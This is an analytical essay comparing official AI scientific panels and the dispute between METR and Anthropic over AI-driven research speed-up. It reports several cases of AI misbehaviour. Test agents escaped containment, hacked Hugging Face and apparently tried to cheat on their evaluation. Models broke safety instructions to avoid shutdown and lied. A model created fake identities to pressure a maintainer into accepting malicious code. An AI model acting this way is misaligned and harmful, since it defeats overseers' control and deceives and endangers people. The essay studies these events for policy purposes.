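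Simulated panels may be more useful for finding faults in a questionnaire. In a study of ransomware, the simulated and human panels gave systematically different answers to one question. Lorenz and Fritz read the simulated experts' reasons and found that the question was ambiguous about which earlier steps of the attack had already succeeded. When they clarified it and ran the simulation again, the gap largely closed. An organiser could use a simulated panel to look for such ambiguities before sending the questions to human experts.

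## Official scientific panels on AI

Governments can now get expert findings about AI from official bodies as well as from researchers' surveys. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the UK's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The European Union's Scientific Panel, appointed in June 2026, helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Each gives a group's joint answer, but the three differ in who writes it and what evidence the experts can obtain.

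### Membership, drafting and dissent

According to the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the report. A writing group prepares the text, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. A panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) advises him. The procedures call for efforts to reach consensus but allow the report to note dissenting views. The report should also explain where and why the wider expert community disagrees, much as the seismic committee asked its evaluators to describe the range of informed opinion. Reviewers of the second report included AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

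The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, with no more than two from any one country. The General Assembly appointed them, and they serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are the co-chairs. The members wrote the panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026. In a disclaimer, they describe its content as "a broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

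The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the EU panel. The Commission selects up to 60 experts after an open call, and at least four fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. For each task, it may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU Scientific Panel |
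|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The UK chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | UN General Assembly | European Commission |
| Who drafts | Writing group under the chair | The members, with a UN secretariat's support | Rapporteur and two contributors |
| Disagreement | Dissenting views can appear in the text | "Broad consensus", with no duty to endorse every point | Majority vote on alerts |
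| Evidence | Mainly published research | Mainly published research | Published research, and company documents if the AI Office agrees to request them |
| Frequency | About once a year | Once a year, with briefs in between | As tasks arise |
| Consequences | None that bind anyone | None that bind anyone; governments discuss the findings | The AI Office must decide whether to act on an alert |

A chair with final responsibility can settle a drafting dispute without a vote, and no adviser can block a sentence by refusing to agree. But readers have to trust the chair's judgment, as they have to trust the facilitator's in a seismic study. When 40 authors need broad agreement, the report depends less on one person, but each author has some power to soften the text. The UN disclaimer also applies to the report as a whole, so readers cannot tell which sentences all 40 members accepted and which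 ones several disputed.

Bengio also sits on the EU panel, according to the European Commission. If all three bodies reach the same conclusion, a government should not count it as three independent findings. The overlap in evidence may matter more than the overlap in people, since all three bodies read much the same published research and Bengio is only one of the EU panel's 60 members.

### From disputed evidence to agreed wording

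According to the first full Safety Report, published in January 2025, expert opinion varied "greatly" on how likely people are to lose control of an advanced AI system. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity" (quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*).

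This wording preserves the disagreement, which an average would have hidden, but it does not indicate how many experts held each view or what "modest" means. In the tournament described earlier, the median forecast of extinction was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Someone could call the first modest and the second implausible, or call both modest. A government deciding how much to spend on safeguards would want to know which meaning was intended.

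The second Safety Report, published in February 2026, treated the pace of progress to 2030 in a similar way. It called three outcomes plausible: a slowdown, for example because data or energy runs short; continued progress at the current rate; and a dramatic acceleration if AI starts to speed up AI research. There is evidence for each, so this is a fair account of the debate. But it is also compatible with almost anything that could happen by 2030, so nobody will be able to judge its accuracy. If the report had given the three outcomes probabilities of, say, 20, 50 and 30 per cent, planners could use the figures now and check them later.

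The UN panel's preliminary report cited one study's finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel wrote that if this continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. It accurately presented the figure as one study's result for certain tasks, and the forecast as conditional on the trend continuing.

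The range reflects a dispute over the rate, however. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, while later estimates by AISI and Anthropic were close to four months. If both are right, progress has sped up, and the range does not express uncertainty about one steady rate. If systems can now complete tasks that take a person eight hours, they need 4.3 doublings to reach tasks of 160 hours, about a working month. That would take 17 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower one. Between July 2026 and the end of 2030, task length would grow about 11,600-fold at the faster rate and about 210-fold at the slower one.

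Few people would trust either trend to hold that long. Governments need an expert judgment of when either might break, and the panel's executive summary does not give one. The panel could have polled its 40 members privately and printed the distribution of their answers beside the agreed text, as the Forecasting Research Institute does each month with a larger group. This would have taken little effort and would not have required members to compromise on their views.

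### Consensus, disagreement and gaps in the UN report

The panel's mandate is to document agreement, disagreement and urgent gaps in knowledge. The opening chapters of its preliminary report are most specific about the gaps. They list reasons why tests of AI are hard to trust: developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, models may have memorised the answers, scores are close to the maximum, and some models may recognise that they are being tested. They also warn that most evidence about AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. The economic research mainly covers large firms and formal work.

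Statements about what is already known are harder to weigh because they carry no grade of confidence. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The AI panel's summary uses words such as "may" and "could" without a comparable scale. Its wording on deception also varies. The executive summary reports that AI systems "in laboratory settings" broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A later chapter describes deception as increasingly observed in practice and cites lying and cheating to avoid shutdown as evidence. A graded statement would have required the panel to choose between the first passage, which might suggest that the behaviour occurs only in artificial tests, and the second, which might suggest that it is already common.

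The panel sometimes presents a conflict between studies as a finding. It reports that employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show effects close to zero. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the US figure covers only young workers, the panel gives no age group for the Danish one, and the two studies may have used different methods or periods. An expert who doubted the US result would instead see a dispute about whether AI has reduced employment at all.

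These are faults in a first, preliminary report that 40 people produced within a year of the panel's creation. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, and the panel has promised to update its work as new evidence becomes available. The AI panel could adopt the climate panel's confidence scale without changing its own mandate.

### Independence from the UN and from companies

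The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, appointed its members and provides its secretariat, so critics can reasonably ask how independent it is. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the secretariat draws on the UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO. It adds that the secretariat provides logistical and administrative help and "other substantive support as requested" but does not direct the scientific work, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

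This arrangement offers some protection against officials who want a convenient conclusion, but it does not show who proposed a topic, who wrote the first draft or which members objected. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) complain of the panel's "structural opacity" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Publishing drafts, reviewers' comments and the authors' replies would address part of that complaint and let outsiders see whether an agreed sentence was stronger in earlier drafts.

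Members who serve in a personal capacity do not speak for their employers, but they may still have an interest in an employer's success. The EU's rules deal with company ties more directly. During their two-year terms, members of the EU panel may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and update the declaration when anything changes. The Commission publishes the declarations with the members' CVs.

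Even the EU rule leaves room for judgment, because it covers an expert's own contracts and does not plainly exclude someone whose employer tests models for a developer. That person would have to declare the connection, and the secretariat could keep them off a particular task. A stricter rule would deprive the panel of useful knowledge, as in the second hormones dispute.

### How the EU panel adopts a qualified alert

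Of the three panels, only the EU panel can make a finding that requires a regulator to make a decision. It does this by issuing a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's regulation and the Act set out the procedure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises the Act's grounds for an alert.

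1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this on their own initiative at any time.
2. They set out the grounds. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
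3. If they need a company's documents, the task's rapporteur can ask for them through the AI Office. At least a third of the panel's members, or 20 out of 60, must authorise the request. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs at least a simple majority of the members, which is 31 out of 60.
5. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, with the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the reasons.
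6. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete alert whether to act. It can seek information from the provider, evaluate the model or request changes. Otherwise it closes the alert.

An alert may also lead the Commission to classify the model as having systemic risk. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

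The majority is harder to reach if the rule counts all members and not only those who vote. If 20 members were absent or abstained, 31 of the remaining 40 (78 per cent) would have to vote for the alert. The regulation lets the panel adopt a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object count as agreeing. That would make a majority easier to reach, but a member's silence is little indication that they have examined the evidence.

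Restricted access to confidential evidence is a bigger weakness. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see documents that a company supplies, so up to 57 members would have to rely on what three colleagues told them about those documents when they voted. If all 60 members judged the evidence independently and each was right 70 per cent of the time, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the other 57 followed the majority of the three who had read the documents, the panel would be right 78 per cent of the time, the same as a panel of three. Members with relevant knowledge would do better, but the vote count would still overstate how many people had checked the evidence.

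The AI Office also has considerable influence over a procedure that is meant to alert it. It can refuse to request the documents, and it helps run the panel's secretariat. Under the regulation, rapporteurs and contributors are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid. These arrangements protect trade secrets and budgets, but they make alerts that the AI Office does not expect the hardest to issue.

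A yes-or-no vote also loses information. Suppose 29 members are nearly certain that a model is dangerous and 31 think the evidence falls just short. The panel issues no alert, just as if nobody had been worried. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions, apart from confidential material, but does not require it to publish votes or dissents. The panel could fix much of this in its rules of procedure. Members could record private probabilities before discussing the case, vote simultaneously as FDA advisers now do, and attach the spread of probabilities to any alert.

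No qualified alert had become public by late November 2026, so the procedure does not yet have a record to judge. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice dated 25 November, does not mention one. The panel had met in person for the first time two days earlier and was still defining its initial work.

### Disputes about particular systems

The UN panel came closest to judging a particular case in its thematic brief of 21 September 2026. It concerned an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bengio described the incident as a combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The goal was misaligned in that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation,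 which their developers had not intended.

The panel gave two explanations. According to its press release, the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. The brief separates what happened in July from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but neither does it take the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

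Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel treated the breach mainly as a fault in the model when it was a failure of corporate oversight, for which the law already has remedies. They also question why the panel chose this case, and agents, for its first brief. The criticism is somewhat overstated. Passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* list failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response, all of which were OpenAI's responsibility. But the emphasis has practical consequences. If poor security was the main cause, regulators should enforce ordinary security standards and hold companies liable. If training was the main cause, even well-secured agents may escape as they become more capable.

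Researchers could narrow this dispute by putting the same agents in a properly sealed environment to see whether they still tried to escape, or by training similar agents differently and repeating the test. The panel had no means of doing either. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the panel described about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, figures that METR had already published in August. The brief compiled and interpreted existing evidence but did not add a test that could show which explanation mattered more.

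The panel's brief reached people who would not read an evaluator's report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued a strong statement of support on the day it was published. On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX. The declaration came from an initiative of the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, and its timing makes it unlikely that the brief caused it. The panel's findings will also go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*.

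The EU panel has been more directly involved in an investigation. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on how well people can monitor models, and on AI that helps to improve itself. It then contributed questions to requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission, the companies had to disclose every instance in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their safety practices.

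So far the panel has therefore had more influence through its questions than through its findings. This may be a good use of 60 specialists, who are likely to know which details a company could leave out. It also means enforcement has begun without an alert from the panel. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal cases in December 2026 or January 2027. Companies found in breach face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

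Part of that dispute is a legal question outside the panel's competence. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Experts can establish whether an agent reached European computers, but a court may have to decide whether that brings the model under the Act.

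By late November 2026, none of the three bodies had published a finding that settled a dispute about what a particular model can do. The Safety Report covers the whole field once a year, so a disputed model may already have a successor when the report appears. The UN panel can respond within months but must rely on what companies and evaluators publish. The EU panel can ask for internal documents and could in principle examine, for example, whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. Its October meeting touched on that subject, but the areas of work that the Commission listed in November were evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

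### What members say on their own account

On questions of fact, the UN panel's agreed report is not much vaguer than the statements of its co-chair, Bengio. The panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. At the report's launch, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His sentence is blunter but makes nearly the same claim, and neither statement includes a probability.

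The difference is larger when members judge how much risk is acceptable. Ressa said in the same United Nations press release that the risks to societies, to security and to the human species were too high. The report does not state whether the panel considers the present course too dangerous, a judgment that would not be purely scientific. The report is meant to avoid bias towards optimism or pessimism, and its mandate allows it to inform policy but not to prescribe it.

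Members also recommend policies that the panel itself cannot recommend. Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio told the UN Security Council that governments should license the most advanced AI systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). In October he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems (Report, 2026, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, relaying Reuters).

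Scientists keep their opinions when they join a panel, and a rule against voicing them would drive away many of the best candidates. But when the same person co-chairs a panel, presents its findings and campaigns for a particular law, governments that oppose the law have an easy reason to dismiss the findings. The panel could reduce this problem by having members with no public position on the policy lead the drafting on disputed questions, and by publishing how all 40 members judged the evidence.

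## What evaluators found when they examined the same AI claims and incidents

The official panels have worked mostly from published evidence. In 2026, a few organisations with access to a developer's internal data examined the same claims about AI, and they did not always agree. The dispute over Anthropic's pace is the best documented case. Anthropic and METR each gave several estimates, and outside analysts then argued about what METR's main graph meant.

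### Anthropic's estimates and METR's objections

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and accepted the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of information that appeared after the model's release, namely its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

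METR criticised the design of the staff survey and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up in AI research before full automation. A convener who asked both organisations only for a verdict would have recorded agreement and missed these objections. The objections mattered for later models because the evidence that reassured METR was about Opus 4.6.

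By August the argument was about the speed-up itself. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the factor at less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

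Both phrases fit an estimate of 1.97, but they give different impressions of how likely the true factor is to be above two. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, for example, that chance would be about 46 per cent. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower the chance, but it would still be higher than a reader would expect from "less than two".

| Estimate | Speed-up |
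|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, August risk report, private version | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR, 5 November, from benchmark scores | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, 5 November, from all its evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

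The estimates are compatible, although the public figures alone could suggest that the pace fell in September and then recovered. The September card's figure of "at least 1.5", quoted by thezvi, is a lower limit. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the Haiku figure and METR's benchmark figure differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

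METR published two reports on 5 November: its own assessment of the speed-up and a review of Anthropic's August risk report. In the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about whether Anthropic could rule out having crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

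### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews, and Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and the efficiency of its training methods, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of its spending on AI agents.

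METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled what evidence it received. The company refused a small number of requests, and METR described its source of information as relatively narrow. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met METR's staff frequently, collected data for them and did some of the analysis. An outsider with 11 weeks needs such help. In the seismic committee's terms, the researchers were resource experts and METR was the evaluator, but METR also relied on them to learn which data existed.

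Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had produced. If Anthropic had become better at drawing out its models' abilities, that would account for part of the increase in scores, and the trend would look steeper than the underlying progress. METR could not have checked for this possible error by running its own tests.

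Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway. It had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped this before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, and also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR published a table of the evidence it had seen, including subjects it could not discuss: important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but not what it implies. METR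 also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to criticise redactions less.

### How METR arrived at "about twice"

The only detailed measurement that Anthropic left in the public report comes from the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives the later rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

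Brinsa points out that METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or of statistical assumptions. Nobody can observe a task's difficulty directly, so an index of this kind has to estimate how much harder one task is than another. If a new model solves tasks that no earlier model could, it gains much less when the index places those tasks 10 points above the previous ones than when it places them 20 points above. When METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

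Rodriguez describes the same checks more favourably, reporting that almost every version gave an estimate of around two. Both descriptions could be fair if most of the estimates are close together and a few are extreme. The number of versions above and below two would be more useful than either description, because the finding is about a threshold of two.

The estimate dropped from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, so comparing its scores with theirs would understate its progress. These explanations have opposite implications for the estimate of 1.9, so METR could not just average the two figures.

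METR also judged how much of the speed-up AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. This figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the company would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.6, rather than doubling it. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how the threshold is worded.

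METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to report how much more productive AI made them. The average answer was about 12 times, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. METR still considered the interviews and surveys together consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a simple model of how a 12-fold personal gain could be consistent with a doubling of the company's rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In her model, a company makes progress through more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if better methods had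 accounted for half of past progress, they would have to improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2).

Better methods need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra assumes methods improve by a factor of two to three, so researchers' work has to speed up by a factor of four to nine. She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster.

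The agreement between ten and 12 is weaker support than it seems. If methods had supplied half of past progress, a 12-fold gain in work would multiply the company's pace by about 2.2 (0.5 × √12 + 0.5), and a fourfold gain would multiply it by 1.5, even without diminishing returns. So if staff had overestimated their gains by a factor of three, a company could appear to have crossed the threshold when it had not. People in METR's early 2025 experiment overestimated how much AI helped them, though that does not show whether Anthropic's staff were wrong by this much.

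METR's team did not fully agree even after sharing the evidence for weeks. "Most" of the staff who worked on the project thought the pace had about doubled, and an Associated Press story on NewsBreak mentions internal disagreement and uncertainty. "Most" doesn't show how many dissented or whether they thought the pace had barely changed or had tripled. METR also said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, but gave no probability, so nobody can score its calibration. Collecting estimates privately from each member and publishing them without names would have fixed both problems without revealing anything about Anthropic's methods.

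### Other readings of the same graph

Toby Ord, a philosopher, thinks the benchmark scores may show a one-off jump as well as faster progress. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single large gain. After allowing for this, he estimates that progress sped up by a factor of 1.4. METR's figure for all developers is the same, but only by coincidence, because METR got it by adding other companies' models. dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the scores quite well.

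The two kinds of reading describe the past year similarly but imply different futures. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 29 points in a year, after rising by 15 points a year before that. If the trend is now 1.9 times as steep, scores should rise by about 29 points again in the next year. If it is only 1.4 times as steep, the trend accounts for 21 points of last year's rise and the jump for the other eight, so without another jump, scores should rise by about 21 points. The two forecasts would differ by only four points after six months, so it might take several new models to tell which is right.

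METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training Anthropic completed between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Brinsa reports that these newer models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. dprkay accepts this, but suspects that at least one of the models belongs to the Mythos family and that two others are only earlier or later versions of public models. If so, the three provide less independent evidence than three unrelated models would.

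In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist raises a different objection, accepting that the slope doubled but disputing the cause. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Few people then thought that AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's scores changed slope by a similar amount about a year later, and nostalgebraist asks why the cause should not be the same improvement in training.

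Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this reading some support. Progress sped up on three of its four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which made a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other curves fitted the data nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

METR and nostalgebraist both allow that something other than AI assistance may have started Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, but they disagree about what was sustaining it a year later. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are among the material that Anthropic removed, so nostalgebraist cannot examine them. One public test would be whether Anthropic's pace rises again as its AI agents improve, since a single change in training methods would not explain a second increase.

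Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in reply to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its case that Anthropic had left in. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the graph as METR's whole argument. It also means that critics can weaken the public argument without affecting the conclusion, and that readers have to take the rest of METR's case on trust.

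Some analysts found more support in public data. Rodriguez mentions Karthik Tadepalli, an economist who examined public scores expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. On the same data, nostalgebraist sees a clear change of slope for Anthropic's public models, whereas thezvi thinks a reader of public scores alone could reasonably see only a step at Mythos.

Several people changed their forecasts because of METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up either. A result that surprises the people who obtained it is less likely to reflect wishful thinking. But the analysts who changed their forecasts read the same redacted report, and some work closely together, so their judgments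 are not independent. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her model.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the relevance of benchmark scores. He argues that in OpenAI's and Google's records of employee use, AI completes much shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest, and that progress at OpenAI between June and October was far slower than those trends predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic because, he writes, it has released less than OpenAI. His argument therefore does not refute METR's estimate, which METR limited to well-specified tasks, but it makes it harder to generalize from that estimate to research as a whole. METR's staff also have doubts about existing tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

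### Which disagreements a joint panel could have removed

Some of the disagreement came from unequal access to data. Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 differ because METR counted newer models, and outside critics saw only what Anthropic allowed METR to publish. A joint panel of METR, Anthropic's researchers, Ord and nostalgebraist, all bound by the same confidentiality agreement, could have removed unequal access as a cause of disagreement among its members. It could also have told the public whether the critics still held their views after seeing the unpublished evidence. That would have been valuable even if Anthropic had redacted every figure, since reporting that a critic had changed their mind would not reveal Anthropic's training methods.

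Definitions caused a second set of disagreements. As Cotra summarises the policy, progress in overall capabilities has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but warned that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic once sustained 18 points a year, its current 29 would be 1.6 times that rate, although it is 1.9 times the later average. METR's baseline could instead be too high, because AI may already have contributed something to research in 2025.

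The policy also leaves unclear how much of the speed-up AI must cause. Cotra's summary requires only that the speed-up be plausibly attributable to AI. On METR's figures, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.6, which is less than a doubling. A reader could still find that the threshold has been crossed, while one who requires AI to account for the whole doubling would find that it has not.

A panel could have listed these readings and given an answer for each before anyone knew which would favour the company. Anthropic would still have had to choose among them because it wrote the policy, and it has a stake in the choice. Rodriguez explains that the company planned to have much stronger protection against theft, and closer monitoring of its own AI development, in place by the time it crossed the line.

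Under the threshold's definition, Anthropic could also count progress it expected but had not yet observed. In an early November filing, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra reports. According to Rodriguez, it said in its 10 November filing that it had met the threshold, citing both its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

Differences in inference would have been the hardest to remove. METR's team shared its data and discussed it for weeks, but remained divided. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. This is good evidence that access and discussion would not have produced agreement on this question. A panel could still have asked every member to predict the scores of the next three Anthropic models, and published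 the predictions. Predictions based on METR's reading would have differed from those based on Ord's, and the models' actual scores could have shown which were closer.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised the company's own analysis of its pace, including its position on the threshold, in the weeks after METR's report. According to ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from someone who had studied different evidence. But Anthropic did not dispute METR's result, even though a company preparing to sell shares might have preferred a less alarming one.

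### Reports on incidents

Evaluators can at least agree that an incident happened. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, each published a report on the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

That agreement is probably better evidence that people read the records carefully than that the records were complete. Outsiders could study what the agents wrote to one another only with OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI's logs had missed some of the agents' activity, all three teams working from them would have missed it too, and their matching totals would have been falsely reassuring. Hugging Face, as a target of the attack, had its own records. Comparing those with OpenAI's would be a stronger check than having a fourth team read OpenAI's logs.

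The agents' motive was more open to interpretation. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The UN panel later described them as trying to cheat. Both descriptions can be correct, because knowing how a test is scored can help an agent cheat on it. But they suggest different remedies. A developer worried about stolen answers would restrict access to the answer key, which might do little to stop agents that wanted to learn about the scoring program.

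METR calls its report on the incident a brief independent investigation, and also lists it as a partnership with the company. METR's *Featured Research* includes 22 such assessments, dating from March 2023 to September 2026, and classes 19 as partnerships. The other three, done without company involvement, all concerned models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose models anyone can download. Most of METR's evidence about closed models therefore depends on developers' continued permission, although partnership does not give them control of the conclusions, as METR's criticisms of Anthropic show.

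In a different incident, a developer and a government tester gave accounts that hardly overlapped. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Neither account confirms the other, because Anthropic described what the model did and the institute described what resulted from it, but a reader could easily think both organisations were giving the same reassurance or the same warning.

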